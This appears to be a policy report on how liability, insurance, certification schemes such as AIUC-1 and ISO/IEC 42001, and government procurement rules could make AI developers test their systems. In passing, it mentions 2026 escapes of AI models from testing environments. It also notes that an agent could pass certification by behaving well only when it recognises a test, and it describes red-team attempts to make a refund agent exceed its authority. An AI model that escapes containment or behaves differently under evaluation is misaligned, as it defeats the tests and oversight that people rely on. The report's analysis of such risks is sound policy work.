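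Such awards also face legal objections. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss caused $10 million of damage, an award of $9.8 billion would be 980 times the compensation. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. If the true chance in the example were 0.001%, the right award would be about $980 million, and if it were 0.1%, about $98 billion.

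Large awards would also give companies a reason to hide near misses. The escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing environments in 2026 are plausible candidates for Weil's approach, because the damage was limited but the behaviour suggested a more serious risk. Researchers learned from them partly because the companies disclosed what had happened. Weil's proposal would therefore work better if companies were also required to report incidents and penalised for hiding them.

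### Should outside verification protect developers from lawsuits?

Some lawmakers would rather protect developers from lawsuits in return for outside checks. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify AI models against them. Supporters now often call these bodies independent verification organisations. The bill's original version would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year.

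Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from June 2025, would have protected developers from some lawsuits over AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers if the developers published model cards and design specifications. This would have created demand for documentation but very little for independent testing.

Supporters of verification argue that specialists can judge a model better than a jury can, and can do so before anyone gets hurt. Standards written by specialists could also change faster than legislation. Developers would know what they had to do, which may matter most to small companies that a single lawsuit could ruin. The protection would also create a large market. The developer in the $50 million example faces $1 million a year in expected damages, so it would pay almost that much for a certificate that removed them.

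But the certificate would also remove the developer's $400,000 incentive to test, so the developer would test only as much as the verifier required. Verifiers would compete for customers who want to pass, as in other "auditee pays" arrangements, so the state would have to catch and remove the lenient ones. Victims could lose their compensation because of a certificate they had never heard of. The science may not be ready, since Brundage and colleagues judge that auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by the companies they audit.

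As a compromise, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let a claimant overturn that presumption with evidence of a poor test or a concealed result. The developer would still benefit from certification, but would also still have some reason to look for problems the verifier missed.

Exchanging a liability shield for certification looks better for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. A shield against the $1 trillion claim removes an incentive worth only $2 million to the developer, and a demanding verifier could require the $10 million research programme for certification. A lenient verifier would ask only for a safety framework and a few standard tests, and the developer would have paid for protection without making the catastrophe any less likely.

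## Can insurers make companies test their AI systems?

A company that fears lawsuits can pay an insurer to take on part of the risk. The insurer loses money when the company's AI fails, so it has a reason to ask for tests before selling a policy. *Operational Agency* predicted that insurers would act as private regulators of AI in this way. In 2026 a few specialist insurers began to sell cover that depends on tests, but many others were looking for ways to avoid AI risk altogether.

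### How insurance could pay for tests

An underwriter, the person who decides whom to insure and at what price, first asks the customer for evidence, which for an AI system might include test results, a list of what the system can do without human approval, and a record of past failures. The underwriter uses this evidence to estimate the likely claims, then adds costs and profit to set the price. As claims come in, the insurer learns which evidence mattered and adjusts its questions and prices.

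Suppose a retailer's chatbot has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The expected annual loss is $50,000, and the insurer charges $65,000. Testing and repairing the chatbot would cost the retailer $20,000 and halve the risk. If the insurer then halves the premium, the retailer saves $32,500, which is $12,500 more than it spent.

Insurance can also discourage testing. If the insurer charges $65,000 whatever the retailer does, the retailer gains nothing from the tests, because the insurer pays for the accidents. Economists call this problem moral hazard. To avoid it, the insurer must be able to tell safer systems from riskier ones.

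### Why insurers know so little about AI losses

To base premiums on test results, an insurer needs to know how often systems fail, how much the failures cost, whether many systems fail at the same time, and whether systems that do well in tests cause fewer losses. The last takes the most data. If 1% of untested chatbots and 0.5% of tested ones cause a claim each year, an insurer would need to track about 4,700 of each for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. By then, developers would probably have replaced the models behind many of them.

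Old claims are also hard to use. The law firm Fenwick's market guide, *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, explains that insurers used to cover many AI losses under policies that never mentioned AI. Those insurers had little reason to label a claim as an AI claim. Companies often settle confidentially, as Character.AI did, and near misses produce no claim. In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, AIUC, a specialist in AI insurance, asked the Financial Stability Board for a common way to classify AI incidents and near misses, including the source of the failure and the control that limited the loss.

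Insurers can sometimes cover a risk without a long record of losses. They covered early satellites by relying on engineers' judgement, and crash tests help them judge new cars. Tests could also help them judge AI systems, but crash tests became trusted because people could compare the results with what happened on the roads.

### What the new exclusions remove

Verisk, an American company that supplies insurers with data and standard policy wording, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They come from its Insurance Services Office (ISO) unit, which is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001.

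| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes when they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims. If a hardware shop's chatbot gives bad wiring advice and a customer's house burns down, CG 40 47 would remove the shop's cover for the fire. CG 40 48 would keep that cover but remove cover for claims that the chatbot defamed a competitor. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative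 AI Exposures*. That definition includes almost any chatbot, though lawyers could argue over whether it includes a tool that only ranks job applicants.

The forms are optional, and it isn't clear how many insurers use them. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the specialist insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but his company sells cover for the risks they exclude. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, had seen more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use them. In November, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability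 policies and errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI, including a customer's failure to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated, and claims about the customer's own AI policies and procedures. Several insurers have introduced similarly broad exclusions, and Fenwick reports that they now appear in employment practices insurance too. An employer with such a policy would have to defend a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool at its own expense. Cyber policies have changed least, and some insurers have confirmed that theirs cover AI-driven attacks.

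None of these exclusions makes an exception for companies that test. A business with an excellent testing programme loses the same cover as a business with none, so the exclusions give companies no reason to hire a tester.

### Does specialist cover fill the gap?

An exclusion affects large and small companies differently. Without insurance, the retailer in the example bears the whole $5 million loss. Halving the risk saves it an expected $25,000, so it still has reason to spend $20,000 on tests. A small firm with only $1 million to lose is partly judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the full damages. The same tests would save it an expected $5,000, less than they cost, so it may keep using its AI system without insurance or testing.

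Companies that lose their old cover may buy a replacement from a specialist insurer. Whether this leads to testing depends on how the insurer chooses its customers. Testudo, one such specialist, planned its policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI, and advertised that it would not involve "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Independent Agent. Its tools include reports on a client's exposure and monitoring of AI lawsuits. A company could therefore replace its lost cover without anyone testing its AI for failures. Testudo also declined at first to insure AI developers and vendors, saying their existing technology policies covered them. Some insurers have since narrowed those policies.

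The German reinsurer Munich Re and the Canadian firm Armilla are closer to the testing model. Both examine how well a system performs before they insure against its underperforming, because that cover requires a baseline measurement. CFC, a British specialist, has instead been adding explicit AI cover to ordinary policies, including its intellectual property policy in September 2026 (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Explicit cover settles arguments about what a policy includes, but an insurer can offer it without testing the AI system.

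### The AIUC-1 standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, has made the most direct attempt to tie insurance to testing. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the founders' plan to offer a standard, audits and insurance for AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision. Rune Kvist, the chief executive and a former Anthropic employee, compares safe agents to cars with airbags, which cost less to insure. His co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was chief operating officer of METR, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI.

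The standard, AIUC-1, applies to a particular agent, including its instructions, tools and permissions. This suits an insurer better than a certificate for the underlying model, because a model that only answers questions about opening hours can do less damage than the same model with access to a payment system. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements, which involve the following kinds of work.

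| Kind of work | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 11 | Plans for responding to harmful outputs, records of where the company processes data |
| Process work | 5 | Deciding who approves changes, vetting the suppliers of models |
| Testing | 7 | Trying to make the agent misuse its tools |
| Engineering and monitoring | 28 | Limiting the agent's access to data, filtering its outputs, keeping logs |
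| Alignment research | 0 | None |

Some requirements could go in more than one row. For example, a company can protect trade secrets partly by writing guidance for staff, which is closer to documentation than engineering. Not every requirement applies to every agent, and some are optional, including human review of high-risk outputs.

Six of the seven testing requirements call for outside testers at least every three months. The testers check how well the agent withstands attacks, and whether it produces harmful outputs, acts outside its job, makes things up or misuses its tools. They also test for any further risks on the company's own list. The seventh requires the company to run internal tests before deployment. The EU's high-risk rules require far less outside testing from a company that sells hiring software.

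AIUC gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The company restricts the agent to approved tools and limits the size or number of its transactions. A tester then tries to get the agent to make an unauthorised refund or open restricted data. If the tester succeeds, the company fixes the fault and the tester tries again.

A refund agent that exceeds its authority is a small-scale case of loss of control, so these tests are somewhat relevant to that risk. But an agent could pass by behaving well only when it recognised a test, and the standard doesn't require the company to check for this. The standard also has two requirements on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but a company can "implement or document" its safeguards against them, so it may be able to comply by describing protections that the model's developer already built.

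### Who checks the agent

Established audit firms assess the company's procedures and controls. AIUC, a young company that sells insurance, runs the technical tests that distinguish AIUC-1 from a process certificate, reviews everything and issues the certificate. Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first authorised auditor, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. BSI, the British standards body, assesses "governance, policies, processes and operational controls", according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

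AIUC updates the standard every quarter, a pace the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act could not match. The January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. Certificates last a year, provided the agent keeps passing its quarterly tests. Mindgard also says AIUC has not published a procedure for when an agent fails one.

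In February 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs became the first company to buy insurance backed by AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that its customers deploy. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. At least one AI company has therefore been tested, certified and insured. CFO Dive reported that the accountancy firm KPMG later had one of its agents certified after more than 900 tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The coding companies Lovable and Cursor also hold certificates.

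These totals are hard to interpret, since a tester can produce hundreds of variations on a single attack. An insurer would learn more from whether certified agents cause fewer claims than other agents, but the scheme is too new for that comparison. Companies may want the certificate mainly to help them sell. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) has added AIUC-1 to a registry where business customers look up suppliers.

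### Can the certifier also sell the insurance?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this structure creates conflicts of interest at every step. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that wanted good ratings paid the agencies that awarded them. The customer also chooses its auditor, the agent to be certified, and the tools and data the audit covers. A company could have its safest agent certified and let buyers assume that the certificate covers the rest.

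The founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC itself. This would be an important difference from credit rating agencies, which did not have to compensate investors each time a highly rated bond failed. There is also a practical case for combining the roles, because a company that sees both the test results and the claims can learn which tests predict losses.

The reply is weaker if another company pays most of the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer; it designs and prices the policies for a commission, and a partner insurer pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley, a British insurer, as one partner and says that part of the commission may depend on how few claims there are. If so, a $5 million claim might cost AIUC some of its commission, while its partner pays the $5 million. The partner then has more reason than AIUC to reject careless certificates,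 but it may notice the carelessness only after several claims. A company can also get the certificate without buying the insurance, and AIUC then collects its fees with no policy to lose money on.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". In October 2026 it gained a partner with more standing when the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, joined it in offering an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This would answer part of the criticism if the AICPA could overrule AIUC on the standard or on who may audit against it.

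Kvist points to Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent. American insurers funded its early work on electrical safety because they wanted fewer fires. But the laboratory did not sell fire insurance, so it could not gain policyholders by making its tests lenient.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, and many people expected them to raise security standards. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore looked at how insurers assess a customer's security, require particular protections and help after an attack, and identified features of the market that limit how much these practices improve security. For example, an insurer that demands an expensive inspection may lose the customer to a competitor that only asks for a two-page form.

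As ransomware claims rose, so did the price of cyber insurance. The broker Marsh reported that American prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year earlier. Insurers also began to require protections such as secure backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Companies that had ignored their own security staff now risked losing their cover. This is good evidence that insurers can force companies to act, but they did so only after more than twenty years and a run of heavy losses. When prices fell again from 2023, insurers had more reason to compete by relaxing their terms.

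Insurers often relied on what customers told them. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the customer, an electronics manufacturer, had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A customer can therefore lose its cover over a false answer, but an insurer that had checked the answer could have discovered the weakness before the attack.

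Cyber insurers have evidence from claims about which security measures matter, but AI insurers have no comparable evidence about which tests do. In 2023, Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, compared customers' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that used "hardening", the removal of unnecessary features and access from computers, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication made a much smaller difference, and only when companies applied it widely. Hardening may not explain the whole difference, because companies that use it are probably careful in other ways too.

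Insurance can also make it harder to learn from failures. Woods, Rainer Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 experts for *Lessons Lost* (2023), a study of how companies respond to cyberattacks. They found that insurers often appoint lawyers to direct the investigation, and that these lawyers often advise technical staff not to write formal reports because the reports could be used in court. If AI insurers do the same, the details of a chatbot's failure may never reach the people who design tests.

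AI insurers can require tests from the beginning, and an outsider can try thousands of prompts on a chatbot more easily than inspect every computer in a company. But insurers already face pressure to make their policies easy to buy, as Testudo's promise to do without audits shows.

### When thousands of customers lose money at once

An insurer expects most of its customers to make no claim in a given year. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance per year of claiming the full amount. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and can be fairly sure of paying between $70 million and $130 million. If all 10,000 companies instead use the same AI model, and the only risk is a 1% chance per year of a flaw that affects all of them, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion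 in a year when the flaw occurs.

Ordinary software has already caused losses at many companies at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers. Parametrix, a firm that models such risks, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company using AI agents, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once.

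Testing each customer's agent gives limited protection against a flaw that many agents share, since they may all pass the same incomplete test. An insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on one model, much as it limits how many houses it insures on one stretch of coast. But insurers have little room to spread the risk because there are only a few leading developers. AIUC recommends that banks and regulators track how many businesses rely on a common model or platform.

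AI developers have struggled to buy enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurer owned by the business it covers. Fenwick suggests captives for AI risks that ordinary insurers avoid. A captive can help a company prepare for losses, but it does not involve an outside insurer who can refuse cover until the company improves its tests.

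Limits on cover also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent catastrophes. Suppose an insurer has sold a developer $300 million of cover and the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.01% a year. The insurer's expected loss from the catastrophe is $30,000 a year, because it pays nothing above the limit. It might ask for one or two standard tests, but it would not pay for a $10 million research programme. It has more to gain from preventing leaks of customer data, which cause smaller losses but are much more likely.

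### How America insured nuclear power

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s. American insurers together would offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor, and companies did not want to build reactors without more. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident and promised up to $500 million of government money on top of the private insurance.

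The system now relies mainly on the industry's own money. Operators buy $500 million of cover for each site from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. The two layers provide about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that.

Pooling gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants and share lessons. Joseph Rees describes how this worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The owners' joint property insurer reinforced the system by requiring its own members to belong to the institute. But insurance deserves only part of the credit, because the owners also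 feared that another accident would turn the public against all of them, and a federal regulator could shut their plants.

Cristian Trout proposed a version for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit and legally required to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to respond by modelling how disasters could happen, monitoring developers and lobbying for stricter rules. Compulsory insurance would stop developers from avoiding insurers' questions by going without cover. The scheme would still work only if insurers were willing to sell the cover, and the public would bear any losses above the limit.

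A pool would be easier to organise among 15 developers than among thousands of companies that use AI. If each developer promised to pay $1 billion after an accident, the pool would provide $15 billion, enough for a failure several times as costly as CrowdStrike's but only 1.5% of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The pool could do more good by helping to prevent accidents, because a developer that might have to pay for a competitor's accident has a reason to share safety research with it. In nuclear power, though, companies began regularly inspecting each other's plants only after the Three Mile Island accident.

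## What do governments and companies ask for before they buy AI?

A customer can ask for tests from any company that wants its business, while an insurer can ask only companies that want insurance. Customers don't have to wait for legislation, so their purchasing rules can reach suppliers that no AI law covers, if those suppliers need the sale.

Suppose a ten-person American company sells a federal agency software that drafts letters. State laws on frontier developers don't cover a company that small, and the EU's high-risk list doesn't include drafting letters. The software runs on a large developer's model, so if the agency wants a description of the model and its test results, the small company has to get them from the developer. If the agency's terms also bind subcontractors, which lawyers call "flowdown", the developer has to accept some of those terms too, or the small company loses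 the contract.

Flowdown, in which a contractor passes its customer's requirements on to its own suppliers, is less effective the further a supplier is from the customer. A developer with thousands of business customers may choose to lose one reseller's contract rather than change how it works.

### The American federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, has set most of the current rules in three memos. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses, where the system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, housing, health or similar interests. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, provide human oversight and stop uses that don't comply, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts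 AI Policy Direction*.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22, was issued the same day and covers purchasing. It requires agencies to test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". Their contracts must also let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own evaluations, it must use data that resembles its real work and that the vendor should not be able to see. If the letter-drafting company knew which 500 letters the agency would use, it could tune the software to those letters without improving it on any others. The agency may instead let the vendor run the tests, but it must then get, where practicable, results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

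On paper, this is a better test of a product than the EU requires for most high-risk systems, because the customer chooses the questions. Agency staff can do all the testing, so it doesn't necessarily create work for independent testers. The memo also doesn't cover intelligence agencies, national security systems, or common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to large language models and carries out President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". The order requires models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The memo directs agencies to request at least four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles.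 Large developers already produce most of these, so the minimum request adds little work for them.

An agency can ask for more, including the results of bias evaluations and details of red teaming and of any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. "Bias" here mostly means political slant. A vendor might test for it by asking the model about the same policy in left-wing and right-wing terms and comparing the answers. That test would not show whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

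The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has added its own clause, in force since 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can run automated tests of a model's bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes it less truthful. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may already have been using the altered model for some time.

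The clause also gives agencies time to test replacement models. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor update. If another company controls the model, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access. Zava recommends that private buyers copy these terms, but notes that they lack GSA's bargaining power and that the testing period is useless to a buyer with no tests ready.

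For AI agents, contractors must supply a summary of the steps the system took, to the extent that the system records them. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It could help an agency find out what a misbehaving AI agent did, but not why the agent did it.

GSA's flowdown terms apply to subcontractors that handle government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the main contractor uses signed statements from its subcontractors and records of its own checks on them to show compliance. When the terms reach the model's developer, they may therefore result in a signed statement rather than a test.

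Suppliers have influenced the terms too. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, complained that flowdown was unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download without signing a contract. The final clause exempts fully open models from the terms on foreign control, but not models whose developers publish only the weights. An early draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", which shows that a powerful customer can also push a developer to relax its safeguards. GSA had dropped that licence by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

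### British and European public buyers

British civil departments ask for less. Central guidance suggests asking bidders whether they will use AI to help deliver the service, but the answers to its sample questions generally don't affect a bid's score. Central departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools, so they need suppliers to explain how those tools work.

In March 2025, a procurement group supported by the European Commission updated its model contract clauses for public buyers of AI in the EU. The version for high-risk systems turns many of the AI Act's requirements into contract terms, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. A city council could use it to demand this work now, more than a year before the Act's postponed duties begin. But the clauses are voluntary, and a council that adopts them still needs someone who can judge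 the documents it receives.

| Rule | What the vendor provides | Who checks it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | Information for the agency's tests and impact assessment | The agency | The agency must stop a high-impact use, unless it grants a waiver |
| US, M-25-22 | Access for testing, and details of the vendor's own tests | The agency, with its own data | The agency can reject the bid or use its rights under the contract |
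| US, M-26-04 | Four standard documents or services, and more on request | The agency | The vendor may be ineligible, or lose the contract if it refuses to correct a breach |
| US, GSA clause | Notice of changes, subcontractors' statements, access for automated tests | The agency | The agency can suspend use or end the contract |
| UK civil guidance | Disclosure of planned AI use | The department | It depends on the terms of the tender |
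| EU model clauses | Evidence similar to what the AI Act requires | The public buyer or its auditor | The buyer can enforce the contract |

None of these rules requires a third party to test the product. The effect of the American rules also depends on how quickly agencies act. OMB told agencies to update their purchasing policies for M-26-04 by March 2026, but the Department of Energy (2026) issued an implementation letter in May.

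### Why defence buyers need something different

An army may have to use a system before testing is finished, because waiting could be more dangerous. It also needs evidence about conditions that ordinary buyers rarely face, such as an enemy trying to deceive the system. A benchmark score for a model tested in isolation gives limited information about how the model will behave inside a drone or command system.

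The American rules allow some flexibility. OMB's memo M-26-04 exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. For other purchases, the Pentagon issued templates in October 2026 that list the documents vendors need to provide. Its staff can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

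Britain's Ministry of Defence has appointed senior officers for responsible AI, who help each part of the armed forces apply the ministry's policy on dependable AI. It has also set up a Model Arena, where suppliers compete by testing and demonstrating their models on defence tasks. Karner and colleagues think this could help buyers identify the best models, but warn that AI built into larger systems is hard to test this way. One official they interviewed wanted the government to set thresholds, suppliers to test against them, and the government to validate the results, either itself or through a third party.

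Because of secrecy, police and security organisations often can't describe their needs to the whole market, so they return to the same few vetted companies. An independent tester without security clearance may never learn that a contract exists.

### Questionnaires and SOC 2 reports

A private company usually begins by sending the supplier a security questionnaire, a spreadsheet that can contain hundreds of questions. Most cover things like passwords, backups and who can see customers' data. Buyers of AI might also ask which model a product uses, whether the supplier trains on customers' data and how it tests for wrong answers. The supplier answers the questions itself. A false answer may breach the contract, but the buyer often has no easy way to check the answers.

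Many buyers also ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on how a company protects the data it handles. The AICPA, the accountants' body that now works with AIUC, sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who left during that period and check whether the company closed their accounts.

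A SOC 2 report provides more evidence than a questionnaire, but it mostly covers the systems around the AI. A vendor could get a clean report even if its chatbot regularly made up refund policies.

Reports and certificates can also save suppliers time. Suppose a supplier answers 50 questionnaires a year, and each takes $2,000 of staff time. A $40,000 certificate that halved the work would save $50,000, so it would pay for itself even if it brought in no new customers. A test of one product's behaviour would answer far fewer of the questions.

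### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest AI equivalent to these general security checks. The international standards bodies published it in December 2023, but private certification bodies do the audits, as the think tank CEPA explains.

The company first decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks, and considers how its systems could affect people and society. An annex lists controls on areas such as data, system life cycles and supplier relations. The company writes a Statement of Applicability listing the controls it applies and its reasons for leaving out the others.

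The auditor usually starts with these documents, then interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. At the company selling the hiring tool, the auditor might ask for the latest bias test, ask who approved the result and check what happened after a failure. The auditor also checks whether the company audits itself and whether managers act on what they learn. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

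The auditor doesn't have to rerun the bias test. A company that allows women to pass at only 60% of the rate for men may well keep its certificate if it followed its own procedure for choosing that threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and that the standard for certification bodies makes this clear.

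Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. The certificate held by the Danish company Auditdata (2026) covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes, and states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". A customer who saw only the words "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" might assume that someone had checked the AI in the product. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in 2024 covered four named services. One of them, Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers, and AWS's procedures provide little information about how those developers trained their models.

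The certificate still has some value to a buyer. A company with no procedure for handling complaints or reviewing test results is probably a riskier supplier than one that has both, and few customers could inspect these procedures themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 can also lead a company to do its first bias test.

### How many companies have it?

Few companies held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at first. Informal counts suggest that about 16 AI companies had one in mid-2025 and that the worldwide total passed 100 in January 2026. In April 2026 BSI (2026), which issues the certificates, still described the number as small. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) doesn't cover ISO/IEC 42001, but it counted 96,709 certificates in 2024 for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security.

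Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often buyers require the certificate. Some people in the industry say buyers routinely ask about it in European tenders and regulated industries, but a supplier without it can often answer that it is working towards certification. If most large buyers required the certificate, far more than 100 or so suppliers would probably have obtained it by early 2026. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, also describes the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

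### Has an independent test ever decided a sale?

It is hard to find a documented sale of an AI product that an independent test clearly decided. Buyers seldom publish their reasons.

British police use of live facial recognition comes close. The software compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist and alerts officers when two faces are similar enough. The National Physical Laboratory tested how often it recognised people on the list, how often it wrongly flagged others, and whether these rates varied by ethnicity, sex and age. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups when the similarity threshold was strict enough. At looser thresholds, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often.

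Police forces were already using facial recognition before the report, so the test did not decide whether they first bought it. The result mattered more for how they set up the software, and it gave ministers evidence to cite when they expanded its use in 2025. The test also suited the purchase because it measured errors that could lead police to approach an innocent person, and the police could act on the result by changing one setting.

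### Should governments buy only from audited developers?

Federal agencies now collect system cards, but they mostly have to trust what developers write in them. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments write frontier AI audits into their purchasing rules, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. They also want governments to require frontier companies to have explicit insurance for AI risks.

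These audits would cover much more than the product on sale. Auditors would see confidential information, check the developer's safety claims, and examine how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier AI in general start at their lowest level of assurance, which matches the best current practice. The companies closest to the state of the art would soon move to the next level, where auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them. A purchasing rule could therefore bring weaker developers up to the standard of the best ones without a new law on AI.

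The rule would most affect developers that sell a lot to governments. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a developer that made $20 million in annual profit from public contracts would pay for it, but one that made $1 million would give up the contracts. The rule might not affect developers that give their models away at all. OMB does not require agencies to apply M-26-04 to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, and an audit rule with the same exemption would not cover those models either.

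Governments may also find it hard to refuse an unaudited product. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and an agency that turned one away might have to accept a worse system. Defence officials would find it hardest to refuse if they thought a rival country was using something better. They could end up waiving audits for the models that most needed them.

Buyers care most about failures that would hurt them. An agency buying letter-drafting software wants to avoid false statements and leaked data, and it can test for both. It has little reason of its own to pay to find out whether the developer's next model might escape from a test environment. The government as a whole has more reason to care, because it would have to deal with the consequences for the public, but the official making the purchase has to meet a budget and a deadline.

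OMB could solve part of this problem by requiring every agency to ask for the same audit, so that no single agency had to justify the cost. Developers might still hesitate to invest in expensive audits because a memo requiring them might not last. The April 2025 memos replaced ones that the previous administration had issued in 2024, and M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

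## Do required audits find real problems?

A government can require audits from everyone who uses a certain kind of AI system, whether or not the government buys the system itself. New York City did this for hiring software with Local Law 144. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It has been in force since July 2023, long enough for researchers to collect and check the audits.

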